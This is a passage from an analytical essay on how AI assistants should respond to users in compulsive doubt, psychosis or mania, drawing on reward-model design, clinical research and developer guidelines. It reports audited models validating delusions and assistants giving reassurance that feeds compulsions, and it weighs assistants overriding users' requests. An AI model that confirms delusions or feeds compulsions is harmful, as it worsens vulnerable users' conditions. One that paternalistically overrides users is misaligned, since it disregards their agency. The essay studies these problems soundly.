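Because the scores are multiplied, a reply that seriously breaks the policy scores zero however helpful it is. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as a constructive alternative or support for the user's underlying well-being.

Whether this would reduce compulsive reassurance depends on the policy. Suppose someone asks about the stove for the tenth time in one conversation, and the reward model gives reassurance 0.9 for helpfulness and the gentler alternative 0.6:

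| Reply | Helpfulness | Reward if the policy doesn't mention compulsive reassurance | Reward if the policy gives such reassurance a safety score of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassures | 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 |
| Acknowledges the worry but doesn't settle it | 0.6 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 |

With the second policy, the alternative wins even if every rater finds reassurance more helpful, because the written rule covers what the raters overlooked. But someone has to write the rule first, and it can't apply to the first question in a new chat if the earlier nine questions aren't visible.

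Yuan and colleagues measured other kinds of harm. In a controlled comparison of similar models, people rated 90 percent of replies safe from the model trained with the new method and 87 percent from the model with refusal training. They found the first model's reply more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the second's in 30 percent. GPT-5 Thinking also gave safe replies more often than o3, an earlier model with refusal training, by 9 percentage points for requests with both good and bad uses and 10 points for malicious ones. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the method may not account for all of the improvement.

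The main tests covered illicit activity, erotic content, hate speech and private information, none of which concerns the user's mental state. The method is also designed to focus less on the user's intent and more on what the reply contains. That makes sense for a question about igniting fireworks, because the instructions are dangerous even if the user asks innocently. It suits reassurance less well, because "the stove is almost certainly off" contains nothing dangerous, and any harm it does depends on who reads it.

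### Rating what happens later

Other proposals are meant to measure the harm that immediate ratings miss. The hindsight method of Liang and colleagues shows raters a simulated outcome. It could measure the harm of reassurance only with data from real people on how soon they ask for it again.

Anderson and colleagues want developers to go further and offer an optional mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being. Their 2026 paper argues for a change of direction but doesn't report an experiment. One of their examples is close to compulsive reassurance. A user keeps asking whether someone they like is losing interest, and the assistant answers that the person is probably just busy. Each answer is reasonable, but over several weeks the answers together may help the user avoid facing the situation honestly.

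They suggest three kinds of training signal. The cheapest scores each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate ambiguity. A more expensive one comes from a model trained to predict the outcome partway through a conversation. The most expensive compares whole sequences of conversations by their results, such as how much the user later regrets a decision.

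The signal that is easiest to obtain could repeat the original problem in reverse. Helping someone tolerate ambiguity may be right for a person in compulsive doubt, but it would annoy the commuter, who wants a simple answer and can believe it. A reward model would need to detect when the feature is useful. Anderson and colleagues say researchers must check such features against real outcomes. To be useful here, those checks would have to compare users in different states.

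Measuring outcomes directly avoids guessing which features matter, but one reply is a small part of someone's month, so its effect may be small. To detect an effect of 0.01 standard deviations, a randomized comparison needs about 314,000 people, 400 times as many as for an effect of 0.20. A company with hundreds of millions of users could reach that number if enough of them agreed to answer questions weeks later. But people who are seriously unwell may be the least likely to answer, so the data could again come mostly from healthier people.

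Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that such follow-ups raise privacy concerns and can give biased results. They propose making the follow-ups optional and collecting as little data as possible. They also want users to choose whether the assistant simply carries out requests, thinks problems through with them, or challenges them, and to be able to overrule it. This protects people from an assistant that imposes its own idea of what is good for them. It also lets someone in compulsive doubt switch to the mode that answers the question.

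Part of their proposal doesn't require a new reward model. They suggest that an assistant watch for patterns such as repeated reassurance seeking, slow the conversation down, name the pattern, and ask whether the user wants a different kind of help. A developer could test this in a randomized trial before training on it, and one outcome to measure is the time until the user next asks for reassurance. The trial should include people who ask only once, because an assistant that mistakes an ordinary question for a compulsion could make things worse for them.

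## Whether a more exact rule would suit every user

A developer wouldn't need to know a user's state if one kind of reply suited everybody. Some apparent reversals may come from describing replies too coarsely. For example, "validate the user" could help one person and harm another because it covers both acknowledging a feeling and confirming a belief. If so, a developer could train an assistant to acknowledge feelings and avoid confirming beliefs. The reversal would then disappear, and there would be no need to work out who is asking.

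### Where the finer rule comes from

The psychologist Marsha Linehan made validation a central technique of dialectical behavior therapy, which she developed for people at high risk of suicide. She described validation as showing patients that their responses make sense given their history or present situation, but she also told therapists not to validate what is invalid. If a patient cuts herself after an argument, the therapist might say that her despair is understandable, but not that cutting is a good solution. A person who was once attacked by a dog may understandably fear all dogs, even a harmless spaniel. A therapist has to know a patient fairly well to decide what to validate.

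Psychiatrists have a similar principle for psychosis, which Aquilina and colleagues call non-collusive empathy. The clinician acknowledges what the experience is like for the patient, avoids agreeing with the delusion, and steers the conversation toward coping, safety and professional help. Psychiatrists also ask what the patient believes and how the belief affects them, but they question its truth cautiously, because a blunt challenge can make the patient defensive and damage the relationship.

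This principle is useful to developers because people can check whether a reply follows its most important part. Human annotators in Aquilina's study reached an agreement score of 0.77 when judging whether a reply confirmed a delusion, but only 0.40 when judging whether it validated emotions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Aquilina and colleagues suggest training models on comparisons that reward validating distress without endorsing the belief behind it. Those comparisons wouldn't need to include a diagnosis.

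Few of the tested models kept emotional validation separate from confirming a delusion or enabling harm. In delusional conversations, 73 to 81 percent of the open-source models' emotionally validating replies also did at least one of these, compared with 28 to 38 percent when the user was only distressed.

A reviewer of *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, the audit with simulated vulnerable users, said that emotional validation and normalization (explaining that an unusual experience is common or understandable) are foundations of good therapy for psychosis. This therapy mainly targets the causes of distress and impairment, and doesn't aim to challenge the belief itself. The reviewer saw the danger in validating the belief, a view that supports the more exact rule.

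But the reviewer described a problem that the finer rule doesn't solve. Some people who have had psychosis are so afraid of a relapse that they watch for every change in mood, and the resulting anxiety can make a relapse more likely. Telling such a person that one bad night is nothing to worry about might help, but someone with the same diagnosis whose psychosis is returning may describe the same bad night, and the same reassurance could delay their treatment.

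Weilnhammer and colleagues replied by separating two kinds of risk. Helping with self-harm or a dangerous plan is wrong in nearly any context, whereas the meaning of validation, reassurance and normalization depends on "context, intensity, and repetition across turns." They recommend strict safeguards for the first kind and gradual correction for the second. They added this distinction during peer review and haven't tested a chatbot built around it.

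### A paranoid belief

OpenAI has adopted almost exactly the more exact rule. Under its *Model Spec* (2025), the public guidelines for how its models should behave, an assistant should affirm a user's emotional experience without affirming or escalating an ungrounded belief that might cause distress. In one example, a user writes that television newscasters can read their thoughts. The recommended reply acknowledges that the connection seems strong to the user, mentions coincidence, and asks about times when the newscasters said nothing related to the user's thoughts.

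That reply is sensible for someone developing psychosis, and if the user is joking or trying out a line from a short story, it causes at most a moment of confusion. The more exact rule therefore works well here, whereas enthusiastic agreement might have amused the joker but harmed the user developing psychosis.

It also works fairly well for improbable beliefs that are true. Psychologists call it the Martha Mitchell effect when clinicians mistake such a belief for a delusion. Mitchell was married to President Nixon's former attorney general, and many people dismissed her claims about the Watergate scandal as signs of mental illness. If a woman's former partner really is following her, an assistant that takes her fear seriously, doesn't claim to know whether she is right, and helps her contact the police does her little harm compared with the harm it could do by telling her she was imagining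 things.

The best reply still varies with the user. In OpenAI's next example, the user adds that the newscasters are causing stress and asks why the newscasters might be targeting them. The recommended reply now suggests talking to a clinician or someone the user trusts. OpenAI repeats the earlier recommended reply word for word but now labels it as having "minor issues" because it doesn't respond to the distress the user has mentioned. That reply is somewhat worse in this case but still not harmful.

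### A repeated question

The finer rule does much worse with compulsive doubt. If someone fears that the stove is on, the rule is to avoid confirming that it's on. It therefore allows "That sounds stressful, but the stove is almost certainly off", which acknowledges the feeling without confirming the belief. But Salkovskis advises against this kind of answer.

A better rule for this person would be to acknowledge the worry without trying to resolve the doubt. But an assistant couldn't follow that rule with everyone. A parent who asks whether two medicines are safe to give a child together needs an answer, and responding only with kind words about living with uncertainty could be dangerous.

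In Sheppard Pratt's *ChatOCD*, a therapist who treats OCD explains why timing matters. Early in treatment, the therapist would probably teach a patient that intrusive thoughts are common and don't need to be taken seriously. If the patient keeps asking whether the thoughts make them a bad person, the therapist may answer, "you're absolutely a terrible person. What else is new?" The joke can help because the patient knows the therapist and understands the treatment. A depressed stranger who got the same answer from a chatbot might believe it. The reply would hurt most people and help a few, and describing its wording more exactly wouldn't change that.

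The therapist's account suggests a different rule, in which the assistant answers the question once and, if the user asks again, points out the repetition and offers help with the worry. The commuter still gets an answer, and the assistant doesn't need to know anyone's diagnosis. But it needs to know how often the person has asked, which it can't tell in a new chat without memory.

Even a rule based on the number of questions wouldn't suit every user. Someone with dementia may ask ten times when their daughter is coming because they have forgotten the answer. Carers are usually advised to answer calmly each time, and pointing out the repetition could upset the person without helping them.

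### A harmless mistake

Suppose a widow tells an assistant that the robin on her windowsill is her late husband visiting. "That must be a comfort" acknowledges her feeling without confirming the belief, and she may want nothing more. If she asks whether the assistant thinks it really is him, agreeing would be kind but dishonest. The assistant could answer honestly without an unkind lecture about birds by saying that it doesn't believe this is literally true, and that many grieving people treasure such moments.

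OpenAI's rule about delusions applies only to beliefs that "might lead to mental or emotional distress." The widow's belief probably won't, but the same sentence could be an early sign of psychosis in someone who has begun to believe that birds are giving them instructions. An assistant applying this condition has to predict how the belief will affect a particular person.

A developer could remove the condition and forbid the assistant from affirming any false belief. The assistant could then follow the rule without knowing anything about the user's state. But if agreement would have comforted the widow, the same behavior would still help her and harm other users. The developer has decided that honesty and the safety of other users matter more than her small loss, which seems reasonable because an honest answer can still be warm.

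### Can a reason change sign?

Philosophers have a more general version of this dispute. Jonathan Dancy defends holism about reasons, the view that a reason for something in one case can be no reason at all, or a reason against it, in another. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it's red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe it's blue.

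On a fixed-polarity view, a genuine reason always counts in the same direction, although stronger reasons can outweigh it. W. D. Ross, for example, held that keeping a promise always counts in favor of an act. A defender of this view could say that "it looks red" is only part of a reason, and that the whole reason, "it looks red to someone whose eyesight is working normally," always favors believing that it's red.

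The two sides would describe the stove example differently. A holist could say that settling the doubt is a reason to reassure the commuter and a reason not to reassure the person with OCD. An opponent could say that relief always counts in favor and strengthening a compulsion always counts against, but only the person with OCD has a compulsion to strengthen. In an earlier example, reassurance brought 2 units of relief and then 22 units of harm over the following weeks, so the total was −20 even though the relief itself was good. The same behavior can therefore help one user and harm another even if no individual reason changes sign, so developers don't have to settle the philosophical dispute.

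Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue against Dancy that holism is compatible with general moral principles, because a principle can state the conditions under which a consideration counts. Likewise, a rule such as "settle the doubt unless the person is caught in a compulsion" might suit every user. That would remove the reversal in theory, but an assistant can follow the rule only if it can tell whether the person is caught in a compulsion.

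To refute the idea of reversal in practice, a critic would need a rule that an assistant can apply without knowing the missing fact about the user, and that works as well for each user as a rule based on that fact. Withholding agreement comes close to such a rule for delusions. Answering only once comes close for repeated reassurance, but only when the assistant can see the earlier questions.

### Inferring the user's state

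An assistant could try to infer the state from what the user writes. But the delusion detectors that Aquilina and colleagues tested made serious errors, both missing delusions and flagging them where there were none. Even with a much better detector, most alarms can be false when the state is rare.

Suppose a million people ask about a household worry in one day, and 1,000 of them are in compulsive doubt. A detector catches 80 percent of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. It flags 800 people correctly and 19,980 incorrectly, so about 96 percent of its flags are false.

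To see whether acting on these alarms would help, take the values from the earlier analysis. Replacing reassurance with the gentler alternative costs an ordinary user 1 unit and saves a person in compulsive doubt 20. Suppose also that 2,000 people have asked the same question at least five times that day, and 600 of them are in compulsive doubt. The table compares several ways of choosing who gets the alternative:

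| Who gets the alternative | People in compulsive doubt | Other people | Net gain over reassuring everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone flagged, with 2% false alarms | 800 | 19,980 | −3,980 |
| Everyone flagged, with 1% false alarms | 800 | 9,990 | +6,010 |
| Everyone who asked at least five times | 600 | 1,400 | +10,600 |
| Repeat askers whom the 2% detector also flags | 480 | 28 | +9,572 |

These numbers are invented, and the last row assumes that the detector is equally accurate among repeat askers. They show that a simple count can do more good than a detector that finds more of the people at risk. Combining the two prevents nearly all the false alarms but misses another 120 people in compulsive doubt, and the harm of missing them outweighs the benefit of fewer false alarms.

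Acting on the alarms helps on average if more than about 4.8 percent of them are correct, the same threshold as before. The threshold would be higher if the assistant did something more intrusive, such as suggesting that the user might have OCD. If that did 3 units of harm to a wrongly flagged person, at least 13 percent of alarms would have to be correct. An assistant could instead answer the question and briefly add that checking again probably won't bring lasting relief. This might be less helpful to someone with compulsive doubt, but it would do almost no harm to an ordinary user flagged by mistake.

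An average also doesn't show which users the errors affect. A detector might repeatedly flag people who write unusually or have unusual but harmless religious beliefs. If an assistant keeps treating someone as ill, they may stop confiding in it or begin to doubt their own judgment.

### Memory and questions

An assistant needs some kind of memory to count questions across chats. A developer could keep a count that expires after a day, which is less intrusive than storing "this user has OCD" indefinitely. Even the count can be sensitive, since anyone who shares the account could learn a lot from a record of ten questions about contamination. A permanent label would also be a poor guide to someone's current state. The therapist writing for Sheppard Pratt describes using AI as a tool to compare pillows and, at another time, compulsively seeking reassurance from it about a baby's sleep.

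OpenAI's latest guidelines, from October 2026, give context a larger role. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of people's intentions and preferences. Compulsive doubt is a difficult case for this approach. The user wants an answer, preferably a reassuring one, so an assistant that considered only intentions and preferences would reassure them. The assistant also has to consider how one more answer is likely to affect the user.

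The Sheppard Pratt therapist suggests that people with OCD pause before typing and ask themselves whether the matter feels urgent, whether they want to get rid of an uncomfortable feeling, and whether they feel more distress than curiosity. An assistant could also ask one of these questions after a user repeats themselves. This respects what users know about themselves and requires no hidden profile.

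But people can answer wrongly. Someone may be ashamed to admit a compulsion, and people who are manic often feel better than ever and don't think anything is wrong. Asking these questions before every answer would also irritate people who only wanted to know about the stove, and it might lead some people with OCD to seek certainty about whether their last question was compulsive.

### Standing instructions

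A user can avoid most of the guesswork by telling the assistant in advance what they need. When the therapist asked ChatGPT for a suitable instruction, its suggestion began, "I have OCD. Please do not give reassurance, certainty, or probability estimates." The rest of the instruction is to redirect such questions toward exposure treatment or tolerating uncertainty. The therapist warns that users may need to repeat it because ChatGPT doesn't always retain details.

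This is the least paternalistic option, because the person has chosen it. It also resembles how therapists coach relatives to withhold reassurance with the patient's agreement. A narrower instruction might work better, though, because someone who has banned all probability estimates may later need to know how likely a drug interaction is. An instruction such as "If I ask about the stove more than once a day, don't answer again" would not affect other questions. It also leaves out the diagnosis, so it may avoid the drop in performance that Yildirim found.

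The hardest case is when the same person writes at midnight, "Ignore what I said before and just tell me it's off." Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his later orders, and some psychiatric patients make similar agreements about treatment while they are well. A developer could likewise make cancelling the earlier instruction take effect only the next morning, except in real emergencies. But many people would resent a product that overruled them, even if they had asked it to.

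Standing instructions also miss many of the people at risk. Someone with undiagnosed OCD doesn't know to write one, and few people plan for a first manic episode. For them, an assistant would have to act on weaker evidence and without prior consent.

John Stuart Mill's example of an unsafe bridge suggests how far an assistant might go to protect a user. Mill thought a bystander could seize someone about to cross if there was no time to warn them, because the person doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger was uncertain, the bystander should only warn them and let them decide. An assistant nearly always has time for a warning. It can point out that the user has asked several times, explain why another answer may not help, and still give the answer if the user wants it. But a person acting on a compulsion may not be choosing freely, and the warning may do nothing to stop the habit.

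### What the developers' rules fix

OpenAI gives its rules different levels of authority. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the order runs from root through system, developer and user to guideline, and nothing in a conversation can override a root rule. Users can change user-level defaults. In the October 2025 guidelines, the rules most relevant here were:

| Rule | Level | Fact about the user that affects its application |
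|---|---|---|
| Don't encourage self-harm, delusions or mania | Root | Signs of danger, delusion or mania |
| Support the user's ties to other people | Root | Whether the relationship with the assistant is weakening those ties |
| Treat people fairly | Root | Whether a personal detail is relevant |
| Be supportive about mental health and avoid "unrealistic reassurances" | User | What the user is feeling and has asked for |

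How a rule applies can depend heavily on the user, even if nobody can switch the rule off. In OpenAI's example of mania, a user who hasn't slept for two nights feels close to universal truths and asks for the cheapest flight to Iceland the next day. The recommended reply suggests rest and talking to a professional or loved one, and doesn't list any flights. If the user had asked only for the flight, the request would be an ordinary travel question. The same rule covers both cases, but an assistant has to recognize the signs of mania to apply it.

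The user-level rule doesn't solve the problem of compulsive reassurance, because an answer like "almost certainly off" is realistic and so the rule allows it. The rule also requires the assistant never to change the subject or end the conversation, and to help the user feel heard and explore what they are experiencing, which could make things worse. This is good advice when someone confides a suicidal thought, but the Sheppard Pratt therapist warns that people with OCD can also talk about an obsession compulsively. A user who knows this could change the default with a standing instruction.

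OpenAI's fairness rule is close to Harry and colleagues' proposal that a score should ignore who the user is, but the rule applies only to irrelevant details. In OpenAI's example, a proof of the Pythagorean theorem gets the same score whether the student is called Mike or Maria. The number of times someone has asked about the stove seems relevant to the next answer, whereas a student's name is irrelevant to a proof.

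OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, based on their developmental needs. Age is an easier basis for a rule than compulsive doubt, which can come and go in an evening.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its guidelines around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Some of these values conflict when a user asks about the stove for the tenth time. Faithfulness to the request favors answering again, while care may favor withholding the answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He also complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

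Anthropic relies more on judgment. *Claude's constitution*, which it published in January 2026, absolutely prohibits only a short list of acts, mostly catastrophic ones such as helping to build biological weapons. Otherwise, Claude is supposed to weigh what users want now against their long-term wellbeing, and to accept the kinds of reliance they would endorse on reflection. Users can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help, provided there are no signs of risk.

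The test of reflection fits the stove example better than a rule about false beliefs. The commuter would be happy to have asked once, and on a calm day many people with OCD would rather not have asked ten times. But Claude can't apply the test to someone it knows nothing about, and a wrong guess could be condescending. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Anthropic's Amanda Askell says people share some ethical views across cultures, such as that we like others "looking out for us without being paternalistic."

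Anthropic could also write a more specific guideline. *Claude's new constitution* says the company may add guidelines on particular subjects, such as medical advice, where Claude lacks knowledge or context. A guideline on reassurance could describe the signs of a compulsion and recommend a reply that would do little harm if Claude was wrong. Anthropic would still have to train Claude to follow it, and the company acknowledges that Claude's behavior may not always match the constitution.
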